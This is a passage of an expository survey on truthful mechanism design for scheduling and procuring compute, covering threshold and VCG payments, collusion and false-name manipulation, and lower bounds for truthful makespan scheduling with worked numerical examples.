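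Let w_i(b) be the amount of work that provider i gets if it reports a unit cost of b while the other providers' reports stay fixed. Archer and Tardos prove that some payment rule makes the allocation truthful if and only if w_i never increases as b increases, which means that a provider never loses work by lowering its reported cost.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that the scheduler gives a provider 2 units of work if it reports a cost of 3 per unit, and 5 units if it reports 4. A provider whose true cost is 4 does 3 more units if it reports honestly, so the scheduler must pay at least 12 more for a report of 4 than for a report of 3. But then a provider whose true cost is 3 would also report 4, because the extra work costs it only 9, so no payments can give both providers a reason to report honestly.

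If the condition holds, the payment that makes honesty best and participation voluntary is

p_i(b) = b · w_i(b) + ∫ from b to ∞ of w_i(u) du

The first term covers the reported cost of the work. The integral is the provider's profit. It must be finite, and it is if a provider that reports a high enough cost gets no work. Under this formula, the provider receives a threshold price for each unit of work, which is the highest cost it could have reported and still received that unit.

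For example, suppose a provider gets three jobs if it reports a cost per job below 2, one job if it reports between 2 and 5, and none above 5. If its true cost is 1 and it reports this truthfully, it receives 2 for each of two jobs and 5 for the other, or 9 in total, and makes a profit of 6. If it claims a cost of 3, it gets one job for 5 and makes a profit of 4. A provider whose true cost is 3 makes a profit of 2 by being honest. If it claimed 1, it would receive 9 for three jobs but spend 9 doing them, so it would make no profit.

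With a single job, this becomes an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. The VCG payments in the two-task example are also thresholds. When capacity is scarce, provider 1 keeps task 1 until its reported cost reaches 6. But each provider in that example has two private numbers, so an arbitrary allocation rule must meet cycle monotonicity, a condition Parkes describes as unwieldy.

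*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies threshold payments to language model providers. A user has a workflow of linked tasks, such as planning a change to some code, making the edit and checking it. Each provider privately knows its cost per unit of computation. A provider that handles two consecutive tasks can reuse its earlier processing of the text, which a new provider would have to repeat. A change in one provider's reported cost can therefore reassign several tasks at once.

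The amount of work a provider receives still never increases with its reported cost. Suppose the scheduler picks the plan with the lowest total reported cost, and provider i raises its report from z to z′. Let q and q′ be its workloads before and after, and R and R′ the total reported cost of the other providers' work. The old plan was the cheapest at z, so zq + R ≤ zq′ + R′. The new plan is the cheapest at z′, so z′q′ + R′ ≤ z′q + R. Adding the two inequalities gives (z′ − z)(q′ − q) ≤ 0. Since z′ > z, q′ cannot exceed q.

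In simulations where one task fed 100 others, planning the workflow as a whole cut computing costs by 67% compared with choosing the cheapest provider for each task separately. This was when each follow-on task received 16 times as much text as it produced. The saving was 2% when each follow-on task received as much text as it produced, and there was no saving when providers could not reuse text.

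Threshold payments also allow a scheduler to give up some efficiency in return for lower payments. Liu and colleagues replace the reported cost c with a "virtual cost", c + F(c)/f(c), and minimise that. Here F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is at most c, and f(c) is the density at c. If the cost is uniformly distributed between a and d, the virtual cost is 2c − a.

Suppose provider X's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and provider Y's anywhere from 4 to 10. If their actual costs are 3 and 6, their virtual costs are 6 and 8, so X wins. It receives 4, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. An ordinary lowest-cost auction would pay it 6. But if X's cost is 5 and Y's is still 6, X's virtual cost is 10, and Y gets the job even though X is cheaper. Averaged over all possible costs, the payment is 7.2, compared with 7.6 in the ordinary auction,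 but the cost of the work rises from 4.4 to 4.6.

The trade-off was larger in the simulations where providers' cost distributions differed most. Payments averaged 2.53 for work that cost 1.26 under the efficient rule, and 1.84 for work that cost 1.45 under the virtual-cost rule. When all the distributions were uniform, the virtual-cost rule lowered payments by 1.5% to 3.3%, and most of these savings were too small to distinguish from chance. A scheduler that estimates the distributions badly may lose some of the saving, but providers still have an incentive to report their costs truthfully, because any score that rises with the reported cost preserves that incentive.

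### When the scheduler cannot find the best assignment

The best assignment may take too long to compute, especially when users want combinations of resources. A scheduler might then use a fast approximate algorithm and apply the VCG formula to its results. The proof above no longer works, because it relies on the scheduler choosing the assignment with the highest total.

This example adapts one from Parkes to labs and machines. Lab 1 wants machine A and values it at 10. Lab 2 wants both machines and values the pair at 19. Lab 3 wants machine B and values it at 8. A greedy algorithm ranks the labs by value per machine (10, 9.5 and 8) and gives each lab in turn the machines it wants if they are still free. Labs 1 and 3 get the machines, for a welfare of 18, although giving both to lab 2 would yield 19.

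Suppose we compute VCG payments using the greedy algorithm for every step. Without lab 1, the algorithm would give both machines to lab 2, for a welfare of 19. With lab 1 present, the others get 8, so lab 1 pays the difference, 11, for a machine it values at 10. Lab 2 can profit by lying. If it claims a value of 30, it moves to the top of the ranking and gets both machines. The others could have had 18 without it, so it pays 18 for a pair it values at 19, a gain of 1.

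This lie raises welfare from 18 to 19. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, observe that in mechanisms of this kind, a party's only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better result. But each party has to guess what the others will report, and several such lies at once can make the result worse.

Threshold payments fix the problem in the example. Lab 1 has to rank above lab 2 to win, so it pays 9.5. Lab 3 would win with any bid, so it pays nothing. Lab 2 would have to bid more than 20 to win and would then pay 20 for machines it values at 19. The method works because a lab that raises its bid never drops in the greedy ranking.

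The designer can also choose a better ranking. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham divided each bid by the square root of the number of items it requests. Lab 2 then ranks first with 13.4, and the algorithm finds the best allocation. With m items in total, this ranking always achieves at least 1/√m of the best welfare, and under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee more. With 100 machines, the guarantee is only 10% of the best welfare, although typical results may be much better.

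Nisan and Ronen prove that it is nearly impossible to make an approximate algorithm work with VCG payments when the aim is to carry out tasks at the lowest total cost. Any truthful mechanism that uses the VCG formula either finds the optimum every time or can produce results arbitrarily far from it. The proof starts from a case in which the algorithm picks a plan that costs more than the best one, then raises the cost of everything outside the best plan, one party at a time. Truthfulness forces the algorithm to keep avoiding the best plan, so the plans it picks become more and more expensive.

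VCG remains truthful if the scheduler narrows the list of possible assignments in advance and finds the exact best one on that list. In the two-task example, it could always give both tasks to the same provider, and the work would cost 7 instead of 5. But if provider 1's costs were 2 and 1,000, provider 2's were 1,000 and 3, and provider 3's were 1,000 for each task, the best single provider would cost 1,002, while splitting the tasks would still cost 5.

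### A market for AI agent services

Some markets have a structure that makes the exact optimum easy to find. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, looked for such a structure in markets where AI agents buy services from one another. In their example, a city's monitoring agent detects traffic incidents using camera streams processed by street-level computers and a model running in the cloud. The city and the cloud company control different parts of the system, and an alert is worthless once the vehicle has passed.

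Each component has a limited capacity and supports a set of final services. The structure is "laminar" if any two components' sets are either nested or disjoint. A tree, in which each service depends on one chain of components, is laminar. If the structure is laminar and each task needs just one unit of one service, the scheduler can find the exact optimum greedily, by admitting the most valuable tasks first while capacity lasts. Admitting a task then displaces at most one other task, and never a more valuable one.

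The greedy algorithm can miss the most valuable allocation when services share a component. Suppose component E supports services 1 and 2, component F supports services 2 and 3, and each component can handle one task. If the tasks for services 1, 2 and 3 are worth 8, 10 and 7, the algorithm admits the task worth 10. That task uses both components and excludes the other two, which are worth 15 together.

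Lovén and colleagues ran 32,020 simulations. Their main comparison used three networks with the same eight components and capacities: a tree, a network in which every internal component supported every final service, and the tree with one extra link that made two sets overlap. At high load, the greedy algorithm missed the optimum in 14.7% of rounds on the network with the extra link and never on the other two. Even the worst of 2,000 rounds achieved 95.3% of the optimal value.

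The researchers also had one agent at a time try a range of false reports under VCG payments, at 20 levels of competition for capacity. On the two laminar networks, lying never benefited the agent. On the network with the extra link, it helped at the 13 levels where the greedy algorithm failed to find the optimum and at none of the other seven. One would expect this pattern from Nisan and Ronen's results. It also means that the greedy algorithm, not the extra link itself, caused the failure. With eight components, a scheduler could compute the exact optimum, as they did for comparison, and VCG would then be truthful on that network too.

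For larger systems, the architecture adds an "integrator", an intermediary that bundles several components into one service with a single stated capacity. It can hide an overlap from the market by offering less than the components could deliver. On the network with the extra link, this eliminated the greedy algorithm's failures and cut median delay at high load by 17%. However, the shorter delay came from turning away about a fifth of the tasks, and the 17% figure excludes any time the integrator itself might need. Integrators were also assumed to be honest in the simulations, although a real one might misstate its capacity.

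Most of the simulations replaced VCG with a market that adjusts prices over 15 steps. Agents could manipulate this market even on the tree, usually by overstating their values by 10% to 30%. On the tree, agents gained by lying in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% at a tenth of that capacity. A posted price that rises and falls with demand requires no reports of value. At high load, it produced more value than the price-adjusting market in four of six comparisons, even though agents in that market were reporting honestly. At medium load, the price-adjusting market did better in all six.

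### Collusion, false names and thin competition

VCG protects against a single party that lies under its own name, but not against providers that collude. In the two-task example, suppose again that providers can take several tasks, and that providers 1 and 2 agree to lie. Provider 2 claims that task 1 would cost it 6 instead of 4, and provider 1 claims that task 2 would cost it 7 instead of 5. Neither was going to win the other's task, so the assignment doesn't change. But their payments rise from 4 and 5 to 6 and 7, as if capacity had been scarce, and only provider 3's costs keep them from rising further.

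*Collusion in VCG Path Procurement Auctions* (Bachrach, Key and Zadimoghaddam, 2016) shows how much providers can gain by colluding when a job needs several of them. Suppose a buyer wants to send data across a network. One route has three links that cost 1 each, and the other has two links that cost 2 each. If all owners report their costs honestly, each link on the cheaper route receives 2, so the buyer pays 6 for work that costs 3. If the owners of those three links all claim a cost of zero, each link receives 4 and the buyer pays 12.

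The owners of the more expensive route can collude as well. If both claim a cost of zero, they win and receive 3 each, and the work costs 4 instead of 3. The worst case is a deal between one owner on each route. One of them claims a cost of 100, which makes the other route almost irreplaceable, and the two split the proceeds. Colluders who control every alternative can demand as much as the buyer is able to pay. Disagreements over how to share the money sometimes prevent a deal, but Bachrach and colleagues prove that a stable split exists in several common cases, including one where all the colluders are on the cheapest route.

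A single provider can get a similar result by registering under two names. Suppose a job has two halves, provider X can do each half at a cost of 2, and its only rival would do the whole job for 6. Under its own name, X receives 6. If it registers as two providers with one half each, VCG pays each of them 6 − 2 = 4, for a total of 8. If both names also report a cost of zero, the total is 12.

The same problem affects auctions that sell combinations of items. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) cites a proof that no auction of this kind can be both efficient and immune to false names. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, an immune auction with m items achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare in the worst case. With nine items, that is 20%. Verifying who is behind each account may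 therefore cost less than the welfare lost by using an immune auction.

Even without manipulation, VCG can pay far more than the work costs. If provider 3 leaves the two-task market and each provider can take only one task, nobody can replace provider 1 or provider 2. If each task is worth 20 to its owner, VCG pays each provider 20, or 40 in total for work that costs 5.

A rival with similar costs doesn't always solve this. Suppose the cheapest route across a network has ten links that cost 0.3 each, and the alternative route costs 4. Each of the ten owners receives 4 − 2.7 = 1.3, so the buyer pays 13 for work that costs 3. Archer and Tardos report that every reasonable truthful mechanism for buying a route can overpay in this way, by a factor that grows with the number of links. The scheduler can check for this before it commits to VCG by taking past or estimated costs, removing one provider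 at a time and calculating how much more the work would cost without that provider.

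## When the aim is to finish early

VCG minimises the total cost of the work, but sometimes the scheduler cares more about when the whole batch is done, for example because a training run cannot continue until every machine has returned its part. The scheduler then wants to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. In the standard model, each provider has a single machine and privately knows how long that machine would take over each task. The provider's cost is the machine's total working time, so the provider's payoff is the payment it receives minus that time.

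Suppose ten machines have ten tasks to do. Machine 1 takes 1 hour for each task, and every other machine takes 1.01 hours. VCG gives all ten tasks to machine 1, because this minimizes the machines' total working time. The batch then takes 10 hours, although it would take only 1.01 hours if each machine did one task. With n machines and n such tasks, VCG's makespan is n hours, when about 1 hour is possible.

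VCG never does worse than this. Let S be the total working time when each task goes to the machine that can do it fastest. VCG's makespan is at most S, which it reaches if one machine gets everything. Any schedule involves at least S hours of work, so at least one of the n machines must work for S/n hours or more. The worst-case ratio of VCG's makespan to the shortest possible one, called its approximation ratio, is therefore n.

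In general, no payments can make honesty the best choice if the schedule is always the one with the shortest makespan.

### Why two machines already lose a factor of two

Nisan and Ronen proved that every deterministic truthful mechanism (one that makes no random choices) has a ratio of at least 2, even with only two machines. Given the other machines' reports, a truthful mechanism in effect offers a machine a price for each set of tasks. It must give the machine the set for which price minus running time is highest, because otherwise the machine could gain by misreporting its running times.

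Suppose machines X and Y each take 1 hour for each of four tasks, and the mechanism gives tasks A and B to X and tasks C and D to Y. Now suppose X's true times become 0.01 hours each for A and B and 1.01 hours each for C and D. Y's report hasn't changed, so X faces the same prices. A and B together now take X 1.98 hours less. Every other set of tasks has improved by less, because it lacks A or B or includes C or D. X must therefore still get exactly A and B, which leaves Y with two hours of work. If X did C as well, X would finish after 1.03 hours and Y after 1 hour. The mechanism's finishing time is therefore 2/1.03, or about 1.94, times as long, and this ratio approaches 2 as the 0.01 in X's times shrinks towards zero.

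The mechanism cannot avoid this by splitting the tasks unevenly at the start. If it gives all four to Y, the makespan is already 4 instead of 2. If it gives Y three tasks, the same argument works after one of Y's times for those tasks also drops to almost zero.

With two machines, VCG achieves a ratio of 2, which is the best possible. With more machines, the best ratio could have been anywhere from 2 to n. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that it was n. They proved this for mechanisms in which the price of a set of tasks is the sum of the prices of the individual tasks, but not in general.

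### From 2 to n

For two decades, other researchers raised the lower bound slowly, to 2.41 and then 2.61 in 2007, and to 2.75 and then 3 in 2020. With 100 machines, the best ratio could still have been anywhere from 3 to 100. The first bound to grow with the number of machines, n, came in 2021. It was 1 + √(n − 1), or about 11 for 100 machines. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below n, so VCG is as good as any of them in the worst case.

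In the proof, one machine, the centre, shares a different task with each of the other n − 1 machines. Only the two machines that share a task can do it in a reasonable time. The centre also has one task that only it can do. If each of the other machines takes z hours for its shared task, they could finish all the shared tasks in z hours by working in parallel. The proof finds running times at which a truthful mechanism still gives every shared task to the centre.

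Each shared task has a threshold, the longest time the centre can report and still get the task. Suppose the thresholds average z and the centre's true times are just below them. If the centre gets all n − 1 shared tasks, it works on them for about (n − 1)z hours. Its own task can add another z hours, which brings the makespan to about nz when a makespan of z was possible.

For this to work, some machine must have high enough thresholds. In the simplest case, each threshold is a fixed multiple of the other machine's time. If machine i wins a task from machine j whenever i's time is less than half of j's, then j wins whenever j's time is less than twice i's. The multiples 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, and any positive number and its reciprocal average at least 1. The thresholds across all pairs of machines therefore average at least z, so at least one machine has thresholds that average at least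 z when it is the centre.

The centre must also get all the shared tasks at once. Each threshold applies when the centre's times for the other shared tasks are zero, and the mechanism might take some tasks away when all the times rise together. Christodoulou and colleagues deal with this by starting with many near-identical copies of each shared task. They prove that, with enough copies, they can pick one for each of the other machines so that the centre gets all the chosen copies.

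The bound holds even if the scheduler has unlimited computing power. When running times are public, a fast algorithm from 1990 always finds a schedule with at most twice the shortest possible makespan. Private information therefore weakens the achievable guarantee far more than computational difficulty does.

### What random assignment can gain

Random choices can help, because a mechanism that sometimes gives a task to a slower machine spreads the work more evenly. Such mechanisms can be truthful in two senses. A mechanism is universally truthful if it picks at random from a list of deterministic truthful mechanisms. Honesty is then best even if a machine's owner knows the outcome of the draw. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty gives each machine the highest average payoff. For example, an honest machine might receive 6 for accepting a 50% chance of a ten-hour task. It gains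 1 on average, but if it gets the task it loses 4 and may have done better by claiming to be slower. This weaker guarantee assumes that the machines' owners don't mind risk.

Nisan and Ronen designed a universally truthful mechanism for two machines. It tosses a coin for each task to choose which machine to favour. The favoured machine gets the task if its time is at most 4/3 of the other's, and is paid 4/3 of the other's time. Otherwise the other machine gets the task and is paid 3/4 of the favoured machine's time. If X needs 12 hours and Y needs 10, the favoured machine gets the task. If X needs 15 hours and Y still needs 10, Y gets the task whichever machine is favoured. The mechanism's approximation ratio is 1.75, which is better than any deterministic truthful mechanism can achieve.

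For larger numbers of machines, nobody knew for a long time whether randomness could remove most of the loss. The best known mechanisms had ratios of about 0.837n if universally truthful and (n + 5)/2 if truthful in expectation, but the best known lower bound was only 2 − 1/n. In September 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved the first lower bound that grows in proportion to n, in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*. The bound is about 0.086(n − 1), or 8.5 for 100 machines, and applies to universally truthful mechanisms that draw from a finite or countable list.

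In November 2026, three papers raised the bound to (n + 1)/2, or 50.5 for 100 machines, for both kinds of truthfulness. They are *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026), *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) and *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026). For seven or more machines, Li also found mechanisms that reach the bound exactly.

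| Machines | Best deterministic ratio | Best ratio if truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | between 3 and 3.28 |
| 6 | 6 | between 3.5 and 3.63 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 |

With many machines, random assignment therefore improves the worst case by a factor of about two and no more.

### Treating probabilities as fractions

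The November proof by Anastasiadis and colleagues, who developed it with help from generative AI, converts random mechanisms into ones that split tasks. If a mechanism gives a task to a machine with probability 0.3, the converted mechanism gives the machine 30% of the task. The machine's expected running time doesn't change, so if honesty was best on average before, it still is. The expected makespan stays the same or falls. For example, if a task takes an hour on either of two machines, assigning it by coin toss gives a makespan of one hour, while splitting it in half gives half an hour. A lower bound for mechanisms that split tasks, compared with the best schedule of whole tasks, therefore also applies to both kinds of random mechanism.

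Suppose again that a centre shares one task with each of the other machines, and that each shared task takes 1 hour on either of its two machines. When a mechanism divides one such task in isolation, the two machines' shares add up to 1. The average share over all pairs is therefore one half, so at least one machine averages half or more of the tasks it shares. If that machine is the centre, it spends at least (n − 1)/2 hours on the shared tasks and 1 hour on its own task, a total of at least (n + 1)/2 hours. The best schedule leaves the shared tasks to the other machines and takes 1 hour. In the deterministic proof the corresponding average was at least 1 rather than one half, which accounts for the factor of two.

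Researchers already had this argument for mechanisms that assign each task using only the times for that task. A general mechanism can use the times for all the tasks, so it could identify which machine is the centre and send the shared tasks elsewhere. Most of the new proof shows that truthfulness rules this out.

Anastasiadis and colleagues add many extra tasks that at least one machine can do in zero time, and average the mechanism over different numbers of these tasks. In the limit, changing the machines' times for one of these extra tasks does not affect how the mechanism divides the other tasks, as long as at least one machine can still do the changed task in zero time.

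When machines i and j share two tasks, a slight rise in i's time for one of them lowers i's payoff in proportion to i's share of that task, and the same holds for j. Since the shares add up to 1, any interaction between the two tasks in i's payoff requires an opposite interaction in j's. A Laplace transform turns these statements about rates of change into two algebraic equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is that the tasks don't interact.

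This holds only among tasks shared by the same two machines, so the proof again uses many copies. With n machines and ℓ copies of each shared task, the centre keeps at least (1 − 1/ℓ)^(n−2) of the half that it would get if no tasks interacted. For ten machines and 1,000 copies, that is 99.2% of the half.

Wang and colleagues, who also used generative AI, prove the same bound without using fractions. They include each task with probability ρ and track the centre's expected workload as ρ rises from zero. While ρ is tiny, there is rarely more than one task, and the centre does half of each shared task on average. They show that, because the mechanism is truthful, they can replace it with one for which the centre's expected workload is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most n − 1. Such a polynomial can't bend sharply near zero, but the best schedule can change much faster because it spreads the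 work over all the machines as soon as there are enough tasks. At some small ρ, the centre's workload is therefore still close to (n + 1)/2 times the best makespan.

### A mechanism close to the bound

The universally truthful mechanism that Anastasiadis and colleagues published in September handles each task separately. It considers only machines that take at most twice as long as the fastest one, and chooses one with probability proportional to 1 divided by the square of its reported time. If two machines need 1 hour and 1.5 hours, the faster one gets the task 69% of the time. The mechanism draws a random number for each machine, multiplies it by the square of the machine's reported time and picks the machine with the lowest result. Once the numbers are drawn, a machine can never lose a task by reporting a shorter time, so threshold payments make truthful reporting each machine's best strategy.

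In the example with ten machines and ten tasks, this gives an expected makespan of about 2.8 hours, compared with ten hours under VCG. The worst-case guarantee is (n + 1)/2 + 2√(n ln n) + 2. For 1,000 machines this is 669, well below the older mechanism's 837, but for 100 machines it is 95, which is worse than the older mechanism's 84.

The extra terms allow for the chance that independent draws give one machine many tasks at once. Li's mechanism for seven or more machines avoids this by coordinating the draws across tasks without changing any machine's chance of getting a particular task. It runs in polynomial time on average and is truthful in expectation.

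These lower bounds assume that a machine's times for different tasks can be completely unrelated, that the scheduler has no information about those times in advance, and that payments depend only on reports. A scheduler may do much better when one of these assumptions can be relaxed.

### Machines that differ only in speed

In one version of the problem, the scheduler knows the size of each task, and each machine's private information is a single number, the time it takes per unit of work. Archer and Tardos proved that the scheduler can then always choose a schedule with the shortest makespan so that no machine gets more work by reporting a longer time. Threshold payments therefore make it best for each machine to report truthfully, and the ratio is 1.

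For example, suppose there are two tasks, of 4 units and 2 units. Machine X takes 1 hour per unit and machine Y takes 2. The best schedule gives the larger task to X and the smaller one to Y, and both finish after 4 hours. X would keep the larger task if it reported any time up to 2 hours per unit. Between 2 and 6 hours it would get the smaller task, and above 6 it would get nothing. Its payment is therefore 6 for each of two units and 2 for each of the other two, or 16 for four hours of work. Y receives 6 for its four hours. The scheduler gets the shortest makespan but pays 22 for work that costs the machines 8.

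Finding the exact optimum can take too long when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a deterministic truthful mechanism from 2010 that comes within any fixed margin of the optimum in polynomial time.

The model's main drawback is that it uses one number to describe a machine's performance on every task. A server with a graphics processor may be far faster than other servers at training a machine-learning model but no faster at compressing files.

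A less restrictive assumption is that each machine takes either a "low" or a "high" time on each task, where the two values are public and the same for all tasks. Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy found a deterministic truthful mechanism with a ratio of 2 for this case. They also proved that even with this little private information, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 1.1, so none can always reach the optimum.

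### Known distributions of running times

If a scheduler has enough past data to know how likely different running times are, it can aim for a good average instead of protecting itself against the worst case. Anastasiadis and colleagues cite two results of this type. In one, Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg designed a mechanism that runs in polynomial time and has an expected makespan at most twice that of the best truthful mechanism for the distribution of running times. Because the comparison is with other truthful mechanisms, the makespan could still be far from that of the best schedule if all truthful mechanisms do badly. Honesty is also a machine's best strategy only on average over the other machines' running times, so the machines, like the scheduler, have to trust the distribution.

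Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Maria Kyropoulou kept VCG and analysed how it performs when running times are independent and their distributions satisfy certain symmetry conditions. Its ratio then grows no faster than log n / log log n. For example, when every machine is equally likely to be the fastest at a given task, the ratio stays low because VCG scatters the tasks as if at random and is unlikely to give most of them to any one machine. If the assumed distribution is wrong, VCG is still truthful in dominant strategies, but the makespan may be much longer than expected. In the ten-machine example, where one machine is the fastest at everything, the ratio is again almost 10.

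### Predicted running times

The scheduler may instead have a prediction of each machine's time for each task, without knowing how reliable it is. Researchers judge such a mechanism by its consistency, which is its ratio when the predictions are correct, and its robustness, which is its ratio when they can be arbitrarily wrong. A scheduler that fixes the best schedule for the predicted times and ignores the reports has a consistency of 1, but its robustness is unbounded. VCG, which ignores the predictions, has a consistency and robustness of n.

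*Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) studies mechanisms that use the predictions to set a weight for each machine on each task. Each task goes to the machine with the lowest product of weight and reported time, and that machine receives a threshold payment. Because the weights don't depend on the reports, each machine does best by reporting its true times, even if the predictions are wrong.

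The EdgeSkip mechanism starts from a good schedule for the predicted times. It then considers moving tasks to machines that should do them faster, beginning with the largest predicted speed-up, and skips any move that would give a machine too much new work. Finally, it sets the weights so that correct predictions produce this adjusted schedule.

In the ten-machine example, suppose the predictions are correct and EdgeSkip starts with one task on each machine, which gives a makespan of 1.01 hours. If the limit on new work equals that makespan, EdgeSkip moves one extra task to machine 1 and skips the rest, because a second one would exceed the limit. The final makespan is 2 hours, compared with 10 hours under VCG.

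If computing time is no obstacle, a consistency of C is compatible with a robustness of n or (n − 1)C/(C − 1), whichever is larger. Chan and colleagues prove that no mechanism with weights of this kind can do better. For ten machines, the trade-off is as follows:

| Ratio if predictions are correct | Ratio if predictions can be arbitrarily wrong |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 27 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 |
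| 10 | 10 |

A deterministic truthful mechanism outside this class might do better. At a consistency of 1.1, the general lower bound on robustness for ten machines is 11, not 99.

When it has to run in polynomial time, EdgeSkip has a consistency of 4 and a robustness of 2n − 2, or 18 for ten machines. An earlier mechanism by Richard Cole and colleagues has the same consistency and a weaker robustness of 2.5n, or 25 for ten machines, but it needs far fewer predictions. For ten machines and 1,000 tasks, the earlier mechanism uses 1,011 predicted numbers, while EdgeSkip uses 10,000.

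Predictions are rarely exact, so Chan and colleagues also give a version that tolerates errors. If every prediction is within a factor of 1.2 of the true time, and the designer has allowed for errors of that size, the ratio rises from 4 to at most 5.76. Allowing for errors weakens the guarantee for bad predictions, from 18 to 25.5 for ten machines. In experiments on a standard set of scheduling problems, EdgeSkip performed better than the mechanism it builds on in 17 of 21 settings. The predictions were true running times with artificial errors added, so the experiments don't show how well a real forecasting system would do.

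The model assumes that the machines cannot influence the predictions. This assumption may fail in a market that runs every day. If the scheduler uses today's reports to predict tomorrow's times, a machine may benefit the next day from lying now, even if each day's mechanism is truthful on its own.

### Paying after the work is done

A scheduler can often measure how long each task took, provided that the machines complete their tasks. Nisan and Ronen used these measurements in their compensation-and-bonus mechanism. The scheduler collects reports, computes the schedule with the shortest makespan and waits for the machines to do the work. It then pays each machine compensation equal to its actual running time, plus a bonus equal to minus the makespan. It calculates the makespan for each machine's bonus from that machine's actual times and the other machines' reported times.

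Compensation cancels the machine's cost, so the machine's payoff is just the bonus. The bonus is largest when the makespan is shortest, which is also the scheduler's aim. If the machine reports honestly and works at full speed, the scheduler's optimal schedule gives it the best bonus available, whatever the others report. The approximation ratio is 1, even when a machine's times for different tasks are unrelated.

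Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with two machines and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Machine 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best schedule gives tasks 1 and 3 to machine 1, which takes 55 hours, and task 2 to machine 2, which takes 60. The makespan is 60, so each machine's bonus is −60. Machine 1 might try to avoid task 3 by claiming to need 200 hours for it. Task 3 would then go to machine 2, the makespan would be 100 and machine 1's bonus would fall to −100. If machine 1 tried to win task 2 by claiming a time of 4 hours, it would get all three tasks and need 85 hours, for a bonus of −85. If it reported honestly but took 100 hours over its two tasks, its bonus would be −100. But it could take 60 hours instead of 55 without reducing its bonus, because machine 2 needs 60 hours anyway.

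With these bonuses, both machines would do better by staying away. To make participation voluntary, the scheduler can add to each machine's bonus the best makespan the others could achieve without it. Machine 2 alone would need 260 hours, so machine 1's bonus becomes 260 − 60 = 200. Machine 1 alone would need 85, so machine 2's bonus becomes 85 − 60 = 25. The scheduler then pays 340 in total for 115 hours of work.

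The scheduler could pay less, because any bonus that strictly increases as the makespan falls gives the same incentives. Bonuses a tenth as large, 20 and 2.5, would bring the total payment to 137.5. Nisan and Ronen show that the bonuses can be as small as the designer likes. In practice, a very small bonus might not persuade an owner to measure its running times carefully or keep its machine at full speed.

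The mechanism also needs the exact optimal schedule, which may take exponential time to compute. If the scheduler uses an approximate algorithm instead, honesty is no longer always best, as with VCG. Nisan and Ronen avoided this problem for cases where the number of machines is fixed and all running times lie between known limits. The scheduler rounds every time up to a multiple of a small unit, finds the exact best schedule for the rounded times and uses rounded times to calculate the bonuses. This takes polynomial time and comes as close to the shortest makespan as the designer chooses, but getting closer requires a smaller unit and a longer computation.

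## Setting payments when states change over time

The payments described so far are designed for a single round. When the same parties return the next day, today's report also affects tomorrow's assignments, so payments that make honesty the best choice within one round may not do so when the scheduler repeats the mechanism over several.

Suppose three labs share a server that can run one job per period. Their jobs are worth 10, 6 and 2, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The efficient plan runs the jobs from most to least valuable, for a welfare of 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 2 = 17.02. If the scheduler holds a second-price auction in every period and everyone bids honestly, the first lab wins in the first period, pays 6 and has a payoff of 4. But its job can wait, and each rival stops bidding once it has won. If the first lab bids 1 until the others have finished, it gets the server for free in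 the third period, which is worth 8.1 to it today. Welfare then falls to 6 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 15.9.

Bidders can also gain by bidding too much. *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of hockey fans who bid for one ticket to each game. A fan values a game at 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't, and she learns about her taste only by going. One fan has liked 55 games out of 100 and the other has liked two out of four, so they expect values of 0.55 and 0.5. If both bid these amounts, the second fan will probably never see another game. She does better to bid 0.6 and pay 0.55, although she expects to lose 0.05 on that game. If she likes it, her estimate rises to 0.6 and she can keep buying tickets at 0.55. At δ = 0.9, this even chance of gaining 0.05 on every later game is worth 0.225 today.

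The mechanisms below deal with both problems when values are private. They can fail when a task's worth depends on another party's state.

### Paying each driver the others' fares

In the taxi example from Cavallo and colleagues, only the driver knows where his cab is. Under the best plan, the dispatcher may hold a cab back for a better fare later.

Their first mechanism, Sequential-Groves, repeats three steps in every period. The drivers report their locations, the dispatcher assigns cabs according to the efficient plan for those locations, and each driver receives a payment equal to the other drivers' total fares for that period. If three drivers earn 20, 30 and 10 in an hour, the first keeps his 20 and receives 40 more, the second receives 30 more, and the third receives 50 more. Each ends up with 60, the fleet's total. A driver who lies about his location may take a good fare from a closer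 cab, but any loss to the fleet lowers his own total too.

The argument for honesty extends to later periods. If everyone is honest, a driver's expected payoff from state s onwards is W(s), the highest total that the fleet can expect. If he lies once and is honest afterwards, the dispatcher follows some other assignment for one period, but the expected total still cannot exceed W(s). With discounting and limited fares, a driver who can never gain from a single lie cannot gain from a series of lies either. This is true wherever the other drivers are now and whatever anyone reported in the past, so Sequential-Groves is truthful within each period.

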